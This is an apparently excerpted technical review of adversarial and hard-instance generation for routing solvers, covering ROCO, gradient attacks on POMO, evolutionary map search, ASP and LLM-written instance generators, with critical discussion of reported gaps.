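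The framework is called ROCO, short for robust combinatorial optimisation. The same principle applies when the attacker removes restrictions instead of lowering costs. The 2023 conference version, *ROCO*, covers 14 combinations of solver and problem. The routing figures below come from the 2022 version.

The earlier five-city house shows how lowering the cost of one connection can mislead a solver. Its bottom corners are A and B, with C above B, D above A and E at the tip of the roof. Starting at A, nearest neighbour visits D, E, C and B and then returns home, which is the best trip at 15 km. Now let the cost from A to C fall from 5 to 2.5. C is now the closest city to A, so nearest neighbour goes there first, then to E and D. It must then cross the house from D to B at a cost of 5 before returning to A. The trip costs 2.5 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 5 + 4 = 16.5. The best trip still costs 15, since no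 trip that uses the altered connection beats it. The change has therefore increased nearest neighbour's gap to the best trip from zero to 10%.

### How the attacker chooses connections

With 100 cities there are 9,900 connections to choose from, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Lu and colleagues train a network to choose, using reinforcement learning. The procedure repeats the following steps up to 20 times per instance:

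1. The target solver returns a route for the current cost table.
2. A graph network computes a vector for each city. From these vectors, the attacker chooses the city where the connection starts and then the city where it ends. Two choices among 100 cities are much easier to learn than one choice among 9,900 connections.
3. The attacker halves the cost of that connection, and the target solver solves the new instance.
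4. The attacker receives the increase in the cost of the solver's route as its reward.

Training uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. At test time, the attacker keeps the five most damaging versions of the instance after each step and continues from all of them.

The attacker also never changes a connection on the solver's current route. Lu and colleagues introduced this rule to reduce the number of choices, but it also keeps that route available at exactly the same cost. If the solver then returns a more expensive route, it has missed a better one that it had already found.

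Lu and colleagues compared their trained attacker with three simpler searches to check whether the training was worthwhile. Random search makes 130 series of random changes and keeps the worst result. Another method keeps five versions of the instance and tests 25 random changes to each at every step. The third, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts an unhelpful change to escape a dead end. Based on their settings and complexity formulas, each search tests about 2,500 changes per instance, compared with about 500 for the trained attacker. The trained attacker still did the most damage in every ATSP test except one, in which simulated annealing did slightly better against LKH3 on 50 cities.

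Random search, which involves no learning, still lengthened MatNet's tours by 1.4% on 100 cities, compared with 2.0% for the trained attacker. Harmful changes therefore can't be very rare.

### How much each solver lost

The test used cost tables that satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. Lu and colleagues trained the attacker on 50 instances of each problem size and tested it on 20. The table shows how much the trained attacker lengthened the average tour, calculated from the tour lengths they report.

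| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | +12.9% | +10.3% | +5.0% |
| Farthest insertion | +8.6% | +7.0% | +4.9% |
| MatNet, trained on 10,000 fixed instances | +0.8% | +2.2% | +2.2% |
| MatNet, trained on new instances throughout | +0.6% | +2.2% | +2.0% |
| LKH3 | +0.1% | +0.3% | +0.6% |

All of these increases are solver errors, because the optimal tours cannot have become longer. At every size, the solvers that found the shortest tours on clean instances also degraded the least under attack. MatNet is more fragile than LKH3 but much less so than the two simple rules. These results give no evidence that neural networks are unusually easy to mislead by shortening connections.

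The two simple rules lose less performance as the number of cities grows, probably because the budget stays fixed. Twenty halved connections are about 5% of all connections with 20 cities but only 0.2% with 100. MatNet and LKH3 still lose more on 100 cities than on 20. Both are close to optimal on clean 20-city instances, and larger problems presumably give them more chances to go wrong.

The guarantee gives a lower bound on the optimality gaps even when the optimal tours are unknown. LKH3's clean tours are at least as long as the optimal clean tours, which are at least as long as the optimal tours after the attack. Dividing the length of a solver's attacked tour by that of LKH3's clean tour therefore gives a lower bound on the solver's true ratio to the optimum. On 100 cities, MatNet's tours were 5.0% longer than LKH3's before the attack and at least 7.0% longer than the optimum after it.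 Nearest neighbour's tours were 36.1% longer than LKH3's before the attack and at least 42.9% longer than the optimum after it.

By the same calculation, LKH3's average tour on attacked 100-city instances was at least 0.6% above the optimum. Lu and colleagues suggest that LKH3 holds up best because its local search can escape from poor solutions, but they do not test this explanation.

They also conclude from the two versions of MatNet that training on a constant supply of new instances makes a solver more robust. The differences are in that direction at all three sizes, but the largest is only about 0.2 percentage points, and it comes from 20 test instances and one trained attacker per solver. I would need a much larger difference to be confident in the claim.

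### A later test with a smaller budget

Zhou and colleagues repeated the attack on 20-city ATSP instances, mainly to study how to defend MatNet by adversarial training. They trained MatNet on five million instances, then trained an attacker against it for 500 epochs on 50 instances. The attacker could halve at most ten connections, down from twenty.

The attack did little harm to the undefended MatNet. With one solution attempt per instance, MatNet's gap rose from 0.784% to 0.931%. With sixteen attempts, each using a different random labelling of the cities, the gap fell from 0.056% to 0.053%. The nearest-neighbour heuristic's gap rose from 30.5% to 31.6%.

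The 1.1-point rise in nearest neighbour's gap looks like the largest effect of the three, and it is roughly what random changes would produce. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, halving random connections increased the gap by about two percentage points, with a larger budget.

At least one of MatNet's sixteen attempts, each with a different labelling, nearly always produced a good route. A network that failed on the instance itself should do badly under every labelling, so the attack seems to have exploited errors that depend on the labelling. A tougher test would reward the attacker only when the best of the sixteen routes got worse.

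Lu and colleagues had found a larger effect on 20 cities. Their MatNet was 0.14% above LKH3 on clean instances and at least 0.77% above the optimum under attack. Much of the difference could come from their attacker's doubled budget or from averaging over only 20 test instances, where one or two bad routes can noticeably shift the result. Together, the two experiments suggest that halving a few connections harms MatNet slightly on small instances, and that a handful of extra attempts may be enough to prevent this.

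### What each guarantee rules out

The insertion condition leaves few places for a new city on larger maps. With 100 cities there are 4,950 pairs, and the straight line between some pair of distant cities passes very close to almost any point. Inserting Z between those two cities then adds almost no length, so the test fails unless Z is even closer to a leg of the best route. The weaker condition helps only with pairs on the outline. An attacker who relies on the proof can therefore add cities very close to the existing route, but not outlying cities that would force the route to change.

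Zhou and colleagues raise the different objection that the attack works only on solvers trained with known best routes, like ConvTSP, because it maximises their training loss. This is true of the gradient search but not of the condition, because whether Z belongs between P and Q does not depend on the solver. An attacker could therefore try accepted positions at random, run any solver on the resulting maps and measure exact gaps.

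They also argue that neither guarantee extends easily to the CVRP. Step 2 of the insertion proof fails if the van that serves P and Q has no room for Z's order, because inserting Z there would not give a valid solution. If the van does have room, the proof still works, provided that the test also considers sending a separate van to Z alone. The bigger difficulty is that the attacker must start from the best solution to the clean instance, and nobody can compute that for thousands of 100-customer problems.

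ROCO's principle carries over to vehicle routing more readily than its method. Reducing a customer's order or giving the vans more capacity keeps every valid set of routes valid, so the optimal cost cannot rise. But these changes only loosen the constraints. The attacker can't add a customer or increase an order, which are the changes a delivery company is most likely to worry about. Zhou and colleagues add that requiring the optimal cost not to rise may exclude many harmful instances, and that training an attacker by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation and succeeds relatively rarely.

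An attacker also cannot halve a single connection when the solver reads coordinates, as POMO does, because moving one city changes its distance to every other city and usually increases some of those distances. Removing a city would satisfy the guarantee, since skipping a stop never lengthens a trip on a map, but it is a much cruder change.

Even in a cost table, halving a connection can break the triangle inequality. If the cost from A to E in the five-city house falls from 4.92 to 2.46, going from A to C through E costs 4.96, which is less than the direct cost of 5. This can't happen in a table of the cheapest driving costs between addresses, because the entry for A to C would already be 4.96. MatNet's training instances all satisfied the inequality, so some of its losses could come from tables that a real road network would never produce.

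Lu and colleagues' tests of random changes suggest that this is not the main cause. Those changes can also break the inequality, yet on 100 cities MatNet's average tour was 5.0% longer than LKH3's before random halving and 4.9% longer after it. An attacker could also remove the doubt by replacing every cost in the finished table with the cost of the lowest-cost path between the two cities. This restores the inequality and never raises a cost, so the guarantee still holds. The solver would then have to be run on the repaired table, where some of the attacks might no longer work.

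An attacker who moves cities freely or increases customers' orders loses both guarantees and has to run a strong solver on the finished instances to measure the gap.

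## Moving cities and changing demands by gradient ascent

An attacker who does not try to prove the new optimum can move every city at once, in directions that make the solver's routes worse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of attack in *Learning to Solve Travelling Salesman Problem with Hardness-Adaptive Curriculum* to make difficult training maps for a TSP network. Zhou and colleagues extended it to the CVRP and used it to produce the maps on which POMO's gap reached 35.8%.

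### Scoring a map without solving it

The attack increases the hardness measure described earlier, which compares the network M with a surrogate M′, to avoid computing the best route for every candidate map. Zhang and colleagues make M′ by training a copy of M for a few more steps, so it is slightly better than M. The hardness H(X, M) of a map X is (C − C′) / C′, where C is the average length of the routes that M samples on X, and C′ is the same average for M′. If a little extra training would shorten the routes a lot, the map is still hard for M.

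Hardness can never overestimate the true gap, because the routes of M′ can't be shorter than the best route. Suppose the best route has length 10, M's routes average 12 and those of M′ average 11. The hardness is then 1/11, or 9.1%, while the true gap is 2/10, or 20%.

C is an average because the length of the shortest of many sampled routes is difficult to differentiate. At test time, though, POMO returns the shortest of its routes. A map can therefore score as hard when most of its routes are bad but one is excellent, even though POMO would solve it well.

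### What the gradient rewards

The attacker moves each city a little in the direction that increases hardness fastest:

X ← X + η · ∇H(X, M),

where η is the step size. Zhang and colleagues treat C′ as a constant when they compute the gradient, which gives

∇H = E[ (C(π) / C′) · ∇ log p(π | X) + ∇C(π) / C′ ].

The average is over routes π sampled from M, C(π) is the length of π, and p(π | X) is the probability that M produces π.

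The log p term changes which routes the network chooses. Suppose a network solving the five-city house returns the 15 km trip 90% of the time and the 19 km trip 10% of the time, for an average of 15.4 km. If moving E to the left barely changes the trips but makes the network return each one half the time, the average rises to about 17 km, so the log p term pushes E to the left.

The other term makes the sampled routes longer by moving the cities apart, which can shrink the gap instead of widening it. Suppose M always returns the 19 km trip and M′ always returns the 15 km one. Raising the tip of the roof by 1 km adds 1.4 km to both trips. The gap falls from 26.7% to 24.4%, because the 4 km difference is now a smaller share of a longer trip. But the formula treats C′ as fixed at 15 km, so it counts the whole 1.4 km as added hardness and pushes E upwards.

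Enlarging the whole map is the simplest way to lengthen every route, but it doesn't change the optimality gap. The attack therefore rescales the map to undo any enlargement.

### Rescaling into the unit square

A step can carry cities outside the unit square in which the network learned. After every step, Zhang and colleagues replace each coordinate x with

(x − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are the smallest and largest values on the map. They do this separately for the horizontal and vertical coordinates.

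Suppose four cities have horizontal coordinates 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and a large gradient step moves only the last one, to 8.0. The range is now 7.8, so rescaling to the unit square changes the coordinates to 0, 0.026, 0.051 and 1. The first three cities, which spanned 40% of the square's width, now span about 5%. A single outlier can squeeze the other 99 cities on a 100-city map in the same way.

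Rescaling a map's width and height by different factors can change its best route, though scaling both equally does not. If a gradient step leaves the cities spread over an area 8 units wide and 1 unit high, rescaling that area to a unit square shrinks east–west distances to an eighth and leaves north–south distances unchanged. A route that was good on the long strip may be poor on the square, so the attacker has to compute the best route after the rescaling.

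Zhou and colleagues rescale only when some value has left its permitted range, so a small step that keeps every city inside the square changes only the intended positions. Large steps cause the same squeezing under both rules.

### Larger steps, larger gaps

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on a network with the Attention Model's design, trained on uniform maps of 50 cities. They computed the best routes with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and averaged the gap over 100 maps.

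| Step size η | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 12.4% |
| 10 | 14.7% |

The 0.7% at the top is odd because the same paper gives a gap of 1.70% on unperturbed uniform maps. A tiny attack is unlikely to make maps that much easier, so the two figures probably come from different test conditions. The trend across step sizes is therefore more reliable than comparing the smallest steps with the clean maps.

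Zhang and colleagues describe their instances as ten times harder than uniform ones, but by their own averages the factor is about seven at a step size of 5 and just under nine at a step size of 10.

*Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* reports that one step changes a city's coordinate by about 0.077 on average, with a median of about 0.023, in a square of side 1. It concludes that the resulting maps stay close to uniform. But the average is more than three times the median, so some cities move much further than others, and the half of the coordinates that change most must change by at least 0.13 on average.

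The lengths of the best routes also suggest a more noticeable change. At a step size of 5, the average best route in Zhang and colleagues' test fell 24%, from 5.70 to 4.35. Rescaling could cause most of this. If the outermost cities land 0.15 beyond the square on each side, everything else shrinks to 1/1.3, or 77%, of its size. Such maps still look like random scatter, with a few outliers and the other cities somewhat closer together. The two papers' measurements are compatible, but "close to uniform" understates the effect a few outliers can have.

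### Changing what customers order

Zhou and colleagues extended the attack to the CVRP by applying the gradient to customers' demands. Demands are whole numbers, so the attack treats them as continuous during the step and rounds them afterwards. A small step can therefore have no effect. If the gradient raises a demand from 4 to 4.3, for example, it rounds back to 4.

Large steps can squeeze demands together, just as they do positions. Suppose four customers order 2, 4, 6 and 8 units, and a step raises the last order to 80. Rescaling to the usual range of 1 to 9 gives about 1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9, which round to 1, 1, 1 and 9. Total demand falls from 20 to 12, even though the step only raised an order.

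Changing demands this way could alter how many routes a vehicle routing problem needs. A typical instance with 100 customers needs at least ten. If 90 customers end up ordering 1 unit each and the other 10 order 9 each, the total is 180 units and four routes are enough. Each route then serves about 25 customers instead of ten, which is unlike anything the network was trained on.

### POMO under attack

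Zhou and colleagues built 1,000 perturbed instances for each of four settings. The table compares POMO's average gap on these instances and on clean ones.

| Problem | Clean | Perturbed | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 0.144% | 35.8% | 35.7 |
| TSP, 200 cities | 0.736% | 63.5% | 62.8 |
| CVRP, 100 customers | 1.209% | 3.98% | 2.8 |
| CVRP, 200 customers | 2.122% | 16.2% | 14.1 |

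LKH3 stayed within 0.005% of the optimum on both TSP sets.

If the shortest route is 15 km, POMO's 35.8% gap adds 5.4 km, while ConvTSP's gap under the insertion attack adds about 300 metres. POMO's gap is also larger than nearest neighbour's 24.73% on clean 100-city maps, though nearest neighbour might do worse on the perturbed maps too.

POMO's average gap on the 200-city maps was 63.5%, so at least one of the 1,000 maps must have a gap at least that large. Christofides's algorithm, a classical method from 1976, is proven to find a route no more than 50% longer than the best one when distances are measured in a straight line. It is therefore guaranteed to beat POMO on any map with a gap that large.

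Even the best of POMO's 800 attempts on each 100-city map produced a poor route, whereas 16 attempts were enough to cancel the effect of halved connections on MatNet.

### Small changes or a different kind of map?

An average gap of 35.8% would be alarming if the attack had moved each city by a few metres, but less surprising if it had turned evenly spread cities into a tight clump with a few outliers.

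The answer depends mainly on the step size. For training, Zhou and colleagues used a single step of size between 1 and 100. They don't state the settings for the test instances separately. If the test used the same range, its largest steps were ten times the largest that Zhang and colleagues tried.

If the movements in *Generative Modeling for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning on the Traveling Salesman Problem* came from a step size of 5, which is Zhang and colleagues' usual setting, a step of 100 along the same gradient would move coordinates by a mean of 1.5 and a median of 0.46. The mean move would be longer than the side of the square. After rescaling, the map would mostly reflect the gradient rather than the original positions, with a few cities far out and the others close together. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because POMO's gradients on 100 cities may be smaller or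 larger than those of a 50-city Attention Model.

Zhang and colleagues' own results also favour a shift in distribution as the explanation. A step size of 1 produced a gap of only 2.9%, and most of the damage appeared between step sizes of 1 and 5. If the network were extremely sensitive to the exact positions of cities, small steps should have done considerable harm.

Clustered maps can increase the network's gap as much as gradient attacks do, even though generating them requires no information about the network. Zhang and colleagues placed three to seven cluster centres at random in a large square, scattered the cities around them with a standard deviation of 1, and rescaled the result to the unit square. When the large square had a side of 10, the gap was 3.5%. With a side of 100, each cluster shrank almost to a dot and the gap reached 20.0%, compared with 14.7% for their strongest gradient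 attack.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, POMO's gap stayed below 0.5% under milder distribution shifts to two other kinds of map. So a shift has to be severe, or of a particular kind, to cause gaps of tens of per cent. Squeezing most of the cities into a small area seems to be one such kind, and large gradient steps followed by rescaling produce it efficiently.

The POMO figures are therefore weak evidence that the network is sensitive to small changes, but much stronger evidence that it fails on some maps far from its training data. An ordinary delivery round can have the same general shape as these maps, for example if most of its customers are in one town and two are on distant farms.

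Two quick checks would show how much the gradient contributes. One is to move the cities by the same distances in random directions and rescale in the same way. If POMO does almost as badly on those maps, the rescaling causes most of the damage. The other is to keep the city order from POMO's route on the clean map and measure that route's length on the perturbed map. If it is still within a few per cent of the best, the perturbation barely affected the route but made POMO miss it. If the old order is also bad, the attack has created a substantially different problem.

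### Why the CVRP loses less

With 100 locations, the attack raised POMO's gap about thirteen times as much on the TSP as on the CVRP, measured in percentage points. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference.

Part of the difference arises because CVRP solutions are longer. Vans have to keep returning to the depot, so the best solutions with 100 customers average about 15.6 in total length, compared with about 7.8 for a TSP tour through 100 random cities. A detour of a given length therefore produces about half as large a percentage gap on the CVRP. This accounts for a factor of two, but most of the difference remains unexplained.

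A more important reason is probably that changing a customer's demand alters a problem less than moving a city does. The customers stay where they were, and the network has seen millions of maps with customers spread in that way. Demands can also take only nine values, so an attacker can at most choose an unusual combination of familiar numbers. Moving cities, however, can put dozens of them closer together than they ever were in training.

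Customer demands can still matter a great deal. With 200 customers the gap is 16.2%, and the TSP's increase is only about 4.5 times the CVRP's. Larger problems may give a network more chances to send a van back too early or leave a distant customer for last, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this.

The comparison between the TSP and the CVRP changes both the problem and the quantity perturbed. An attack that moved CVRP customers but kept their demands fixed would separate the two effects. If POMO's gap then rose to TSP levels, the CVRP's apparent robustness would come from perturbing demands rather than locations.

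### Attacking solvers with several objectives

A company may want routes that are both short and quick, but the shortest route is not always the quickest. Solvers for such problems take a set of weights, called a preference, and return a route for it. For example, a preference of 0.7 and 0.3 gives distance more weight than time. Running the solver with many preferences produces routes with different trade-offs between the two.

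*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* attacks each preference separately. It increases

(L / b) · log p(π | x),

where L is the cost of a sampled route π under the chosen preference and b is the average cost of the routes sampled on the same instance x. The weight L / b makes routes that are worse than average count for more. This closely resembles the log p part of Zhang and colleagues' gradient, with the solver's own average in place of the surrogate's.

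The attack takes three steps of size 0.01, each followed by the same kind of rescaling. With two objectives, it perturbs 100 clean instances for each of 101 preferences, which gives 10,100 perturbed instances. Its steps are at least 100 times smaller than those in Zhou and colleagues' training, so it comes closer to testing small changes.

Its targets were three neural solvers, EMNH, PMOCO and CNH, and the damage was modest. On a two-objective CVRP with 100 customers, EMNH's gap under attack was 4.32%. The largest gap that the paper highlights is 7.09%, for PMOCO on a two-objective knapsack problem, which involves choosing items to pack and has no routes. Each gap compares the neural solver's hypervolume, which measures the quality of its whole range of trade-offs, with a classical solver's. A hypervolume gap of 4% doesn't mean that any route is 4% too long, so these figures can't be compared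 with POMO's 35.8%.

The attack also reduced the classical solver's hypervolume, so the drop in the networks' raw scores overstates how much worse they performed. The networks had smaller gaps under three ordinary changes of distribution (log-normal, beta and gamma) than on clean instances, which again suggests that unfamiliar data are not necessarily difficult.

The attack was stronger than ROCO on most of the problems, though ROCO still reached a gap of 4.41% against EMNH on a three-objective, 100-city TSP. ROCO can only lower connection costs, while the newer attack can move cities in any direction, so its higher gaps may be due to this freedom as much as to a better search.

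The search also seems noisy. When the researchers varied the number of steps from one to ten on 50-city instances with three objectives, the gap was largest at three steps and peaked again at eight. An attack that reliably climbed towards harder instances should generally gain from more steps. Keeping the instance with the largest gap found so far would at least prevent later steps from undoing earlier progress.

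The paper's defence continues each network's training on a mixture of new clean instances and a fixed collection of attacked ones. It also tries slightly altered preferences and trains the network on the one it currently handles worst. On 100-city problems with two objectives, this reduced PMOCO's gap from 1.40% to 0.06% and EMNH's from 1.19% to 0.57%. On the corresponding CVRP, it reduced EMNH's gap from 2.11% to −1.96%. The negative gap means that EMNH found better trade-offs than the classical solver, which is only approximate on these problems.

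These improvements were measured on clustered maps from a random generator, and the defended networks were not attacked again. Training on attacked instances therefore helped with a different kind of difficult map, but an attacker who computed new gradients against the defended networks might still find instances on which they fail.

### Newer solvers

EMNH, PMOCO and CNH all build on POMO (2020) to solve each weighted problem. The gradient attacks in this section have therefore tested a fairly narrow family of networks, namely the Attention Model, POMO and solvers derived from POMO.

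*Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* also reviews earlier attacks. None of those it describes targets LEHD, BQ-NCO, diffusion solvers or multi-task solvers, which are all recent. BQ-NCO treats the remaining cities as a new problem after each choice. Diffusion solvers start from random noise and gradually turn it into a prediction of which edges belong to the route. Multi-task solvers use one network for many kinds of routing problem, such as those with and without delivery times.

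The existing method would be easiest to apply to LEHD and BQ-NCO. Both choose one city at a time and assign a probability to each choice, so the log p term in the gradient keeps the same meaning. The attack would need more computation, because these networks process the remaining cities again at every step. Multi-task solvers that build routes the same way would let an attacker change more quantities, such as the hours at which customers accept deliveries. A diffusion solver doesn't provide a simple probability for a finished route, so an attacker would have to differentiate through the whole sequence of noise-removing steps or use a black-box search.

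A much simpler option than any of these would be a transfer test, running the newer solvers on the 2,000 perturbed TSP maps that Zhou and colleagues built against POMO. LKH3 solves those maps almost perfectly, so the gaps would be easy to measure. Large gaps would suggest that the newer solvers share a weakness with POMO, but small gaps would be harder to interpret, because maps built against a newer solver's own gradients might still defeat it.

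## Generating difficult instances without starting from a given one

A perturbation attack starts from a clean map, so it can find only failures that the allowed changes to such a map can produce. A 100-city map is a list of 200 coordinates, and an attacker can instead search all such lists for the one with the largest gap. This search is limited by the number of instances the attacker can try, not by how much an instance may change.

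### Evolving maps

Early searches of this kind looked for weaknesses in classical solvers. The evolutionary algorithm in *Property analysis of symmetric travelling salesman problem instances acquired through evolution* starts with 30 maps, each with 100 cities at random points on a grid, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the solver on every map and record how much searching it does before it finds a near-optimal route. The more it needs, the "fitter" the map.
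2. Pick two parents, each the fitter of two randomly chosen maps.
3. Build a new map by taking each city from one parent or the other at random.
4. Move each city to a new random position with a small probability, which falls over the generations.

A solver can search for a long time and still return a good route, so these maps need not produce large gaps. *A Novel Feature-Based Approach to Characterize Algorithm Performance* (2012) came closer to the adversarial definition by evolving maps to make 2-opt's routes as bad or as good as possible. Random maps and the medium-sized maps in TSPLIB, a standard benchmark library, varied too little in difficulty to show what makes a map hard for 2-opt.

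Early versions changed the map only slightly at each step. In *Feature-Based Diversity Optimization for Problem Instance Classification* (2015), nine mutations out of ten moved a city by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.025, on a square of side 1. Bossek, Kerschke and colleagues (2019) point out that a large map will probably still look uniform after thousands of such changes. They would gather 30 cities in one corner only if almost every intermediate map were harder than the one before, and difficulty rarely rises that smoothly.

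Bossek and colleagues therefore introduced mutations that move many cities at once. An explosion picks a random centre and pushes every city within a certain radius out beyond it, leaving a hole. A circle of radius 0.2 covers about an eighth of the unit square, so one explosion on a uniform 100-city map moves about 13 cities. An implosion pulls cities towards a point, and a cluster mutation gathers a random subset of them into a circular clump. Rotation turns a group of cities around a pivot, which changes their distances to the other cities, unlike POMO's test-time rotation of the whole map, which preserves all distances.

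*Exploring the Feature Space of TSP Instances Using Quality Diversity* (2022) describes a search that keeps five instances and adds one mutated instance per round. Repeated runs produced a much wider range of instances than earlier methods, although the algorithm did not reward variety.

The mutations are also useful without selection. *Combinatorial Optimization with Policy Adaptation using Latent Space Search* (2023) applied nine of them to uniform TSP and CVRP instances to build test sets for neural solvers. Results on these sets measure ordinary distribution shift rather than the effect of an attack.

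### Easy for one solver, hard for another

An evolved map may be slow for every solver. To rule this out, later work compared two of the best heuristics, LKH (the predecessor of LKH3) and EAX, a genetic algorithm that recombines the edges of good routes. The fitness of a map is the ratio of their average running times, with a heavy penalty for runs that hit the time limit. A map that takes LKH ten minutes and EAX one minute has a ratio of 10, while a map that takes both ten minutes has a ratio of 1 and does not separate the solvers.

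*Deep Learning as a Competitive Feature-Free Approach for Automated Algorithm Selection* (2020) used this method to evolve 1,000 maps of 1,000 cities. EAX was faster on half of them and LKH on the other half. Maps that were hard for EAX took much more effort to find, which the paper interprets as evidence that EAX is generally the better solver. That is reasonable, although the mutations might just be bad at producing maps that are hard for EAX. According to *Generating Instances with Performance Differences for More Than Just Two Algorithms* (2021), efficient generation for more than two solvers still seemed to be an open problem.

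A search for maps that are hard for a neural construction solver such as POMO would do better to maximize the length of POMO's route divided by the length of farthest insertion's route than to maximize running time, because POMO takes the same number of steps on every 100-city map. Both programs are fast enough to run on many thousands of candidate maps.

*Few-shots Parallel Algorithm Portfolio Construction via Co-evolution* (2020) evolves TSP instances together with the solver, which is a portfolio of LKH versions with different settings. It searches for instances on which the portfolio performs poorly, and for new settings that perform better on them.

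### Training a generator against the solver

Unlike an evolutionary search, which returns individual instances, a trained generator can produce as many as needed, which is useful for training a solver. GANCO, introduced by Xin and colleagues in 2022, alternates between training a generator and training a solver. It uses reinforcement learning to train the generator to produce instances that the current solver handles badly, then trains the solver on those instances.

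Simple alternation can go round in circles. The generator makes clustered maps, the solver learns them and gets worse at uniform ones, and the generator goes back to uniform maps. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *ASP*, avoid this by keeping old solvers and old generators and treating the choice among them as a game. Suppose there are two of each, with these invented gaps:

| | Uniform maps | Clustered maps |
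|---|---|---|
| Solver 1 | 1% | 20% |
| Solver 2 | 9% | 2% |

If the generator side always chose clustered maps, the solver side would choose solver 2, whose gap on them is only 2%. The generator side does best with 69% uniform maps and 31% clustered ones, because both solvers then have an average gap of 6.8% and the solver side gains nothing by choosing one over the other. This is the game's Nash equilibrium. ASP trains a new solver on the equilibrium mixture of maps and a new generator against the equilibrium mixture of solvers, adds both to the table, and recomputes the equilibrium.

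The new generator, with parameters γ, maximises

E[ gap(S, I) ],

where S is a solver drawn from the mixture and I is an instance drawn from the generator. The gradient has the same form as REINFORCE, with the generator now in the solver's place:

E[ gap(S, I) · ∇ log P(I; γ) ].

The formula makes maps with large gaps more likely. It requires the exact probability P(I; γ) of each map, so Wang and colleagues use Real-NVP, a network that turns random numbers into coordinates with a reversible function. Where the function stretches a region to twice its size, the probability density there halves, and the network can compute the amount of stretching exactly.

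Using the gap also avoids treating a map as difficult just because its route is long, since a perfect solver has a gap of zero on every map. But calculating the gap requires an optimal route for each map, which Wang and colleagues consider too much computation during training. They therefore drop the optimum from the solver's objective. This does little harm, because the optimum doesn't depend on the solver's weights, so dropping it only changes how much each map counts.

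They write that the generator's objective can also omit the optimal route length. The generator would then be rewarded for long routes even when the solver makes no mistake. A spread-out map that the solver solves perfectly, with a route of length 7.8, would score higher than a clustered map on which it returns a route of length 6 when the best is 4. The generator would learn to avoid the clusters that produce some of the largest known gaps.

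Wang and colleagues tested ASP on maps that were in neither solver's training data. To make each map, they placed cities uniformly, shifted each city by random Gaussian noise and rescaled the result. The ASP versions had also trained on sizes from 20 to 100 cities, while the ordinary versions used a separate network for each size.

| Solver | 20 cities | 50 cities | 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
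| Farthest insertion | 2.91% | 6.01% | 7.49% |
| Attention Model | 5.95% | 65.77% | 53.30% |
| Attention Model with ASP | 1.81% | 3.98% | 5.60% |
| POMO | 0.01% | 0.42% | 2.81% |
| POMO with ASP | 0.09% | 0.59% | 1.67% |

The Attention Model does much worse than farthest insertion on the same maps, a direct comparison that was missing from the insertion attack on ConvTSP. I would not rely on the size of the difference, though. POMO does only slightly worse on these maps than usual, and Wang and colleagues' Attention Model had an average gap of only 10.69% on 35 TSPLIB maps, many with more than 100 cities. A gap above 50% on slightly blurred uniform maps suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

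ASP made POMO slightly worse on the two smaller sizes and better on 100 cities. POMO's average gap fell from 1.09% to 0.78%, a reduction of 28%, although the paper's text gives 49.4%. Wang and colleagues found that POMO did about as well on the TSP when it simply trained on uniform maps of mixed sizes, so the generator seems to have contributed little there.

The results on 53 benchmark CVRP instances look better, with POMO's average gap falling from 6.10% to 3.32%. About 60% of that improvement comes from four instances, on which the gap fell from 23–33% to 5–7%. In all four, a van serves only three or four customers per trip, compared with about ten in POMO's 100-customer training instances. So an ordinary benchmark already contains instances with gaps close to those of the attacked TSP maps, and they probably stand out because their orders are large relative to the van's capacity.

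### Generators written by language models

Large language models can write heuristics as computer programs. FunSearch and EoH prompt a model for many versions of a program, test them, and prompt it again to improve the best. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second loop in which the model writes programs that generate instances. The first loop favours heuristics with small gaps on the current instances. The second favours generators whose instances produce large gaps for the current heuristics, and includes a rule that keeps the generators varied. After each change, the model also writes a short diagnosis of what helped or hurt, which is included in later prompts.

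The generator's score is

(average cost of the heuristic's routes / average best-known cost) − 1.

Dividing by the best-known cost keeps the search from rewarding long routes. But the formula is a ratio of averages, so it gives less weight to failures on maps with short routes than an average gap would. If a heuristic returns a route of length 2 on a map where the optimum is 1, and an optimal route of length 9 on another map, the average gap is 50%, while the formula gives 11/10 − 1, or 10%.

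The TSP experiments targeted two methods. Ant colony optimisation builds many routes at random and gradually favours the edges of the better ones. Guided local search improves a route by small exchanges and, whenever it gets stuck, penalises some of the route's edges, which are chosen by a rule the language model writes. With guided local search on standard maps of 400 to 900 cities, FunSearch's heuristic had gaps of 0.7–2.1% and EoH's had gaps of 1.6–3.3%. On the evolved maps, the gaps rose to 8.4–13.3% for FunSearch and 8.8–13.6% for EoH.

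The two heuristics' gaps on the evolved maps differ by at most about half a percentage point at each of these sizes, compared with about one point on standard maps. Duan and colleagues also report that KGLS, a guided local search designed by people, performs markedly worse on the evolved maps. The difficulty therefore probably comes more from guided local search in general, or the time allowed for it, than from anything a language model wrote. Running LKH3 on these maps would help to settle this.

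ACEvo's own heuristic had smaller gaps than the others on the evolved maps. This is unsurprising, because it had evolved alongside the generators. The test was a transfer attack on FunSearch and EoH, which had not been exposed to these maps before.

The method needs only the lengths of a solver's routes, so it could target POMO without modification. A person can also read the program and see what kind of map it draws, which is an advantage over a trained generator like Real-NVP.

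### A fixed-budget search against one's own solver

Researchers who introduce a new solver usually test it on random instances or an established benchmark. *Hard Instances on Demand* (Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei, 2026) proposes that they also publish the hardest instances that a fixed-budget search finds for that solver. The search treats an instance as a list of numbers and the solver as a black box. It tries a list, measures the solver's result on it, and uses that result to choose the next list.

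They use Nevergrad, a software library with several hundred search methods, and recommend this procedure:

1. Choose an instance size at which the solver needs 100 to 200 milliseconds for a random instance.
2. Run a fixed set of 20 search methods twice each, with 15,000 evaluations per run.
3. Run the best two or three kinds of method five times each, with 100,000 evaluations per run.

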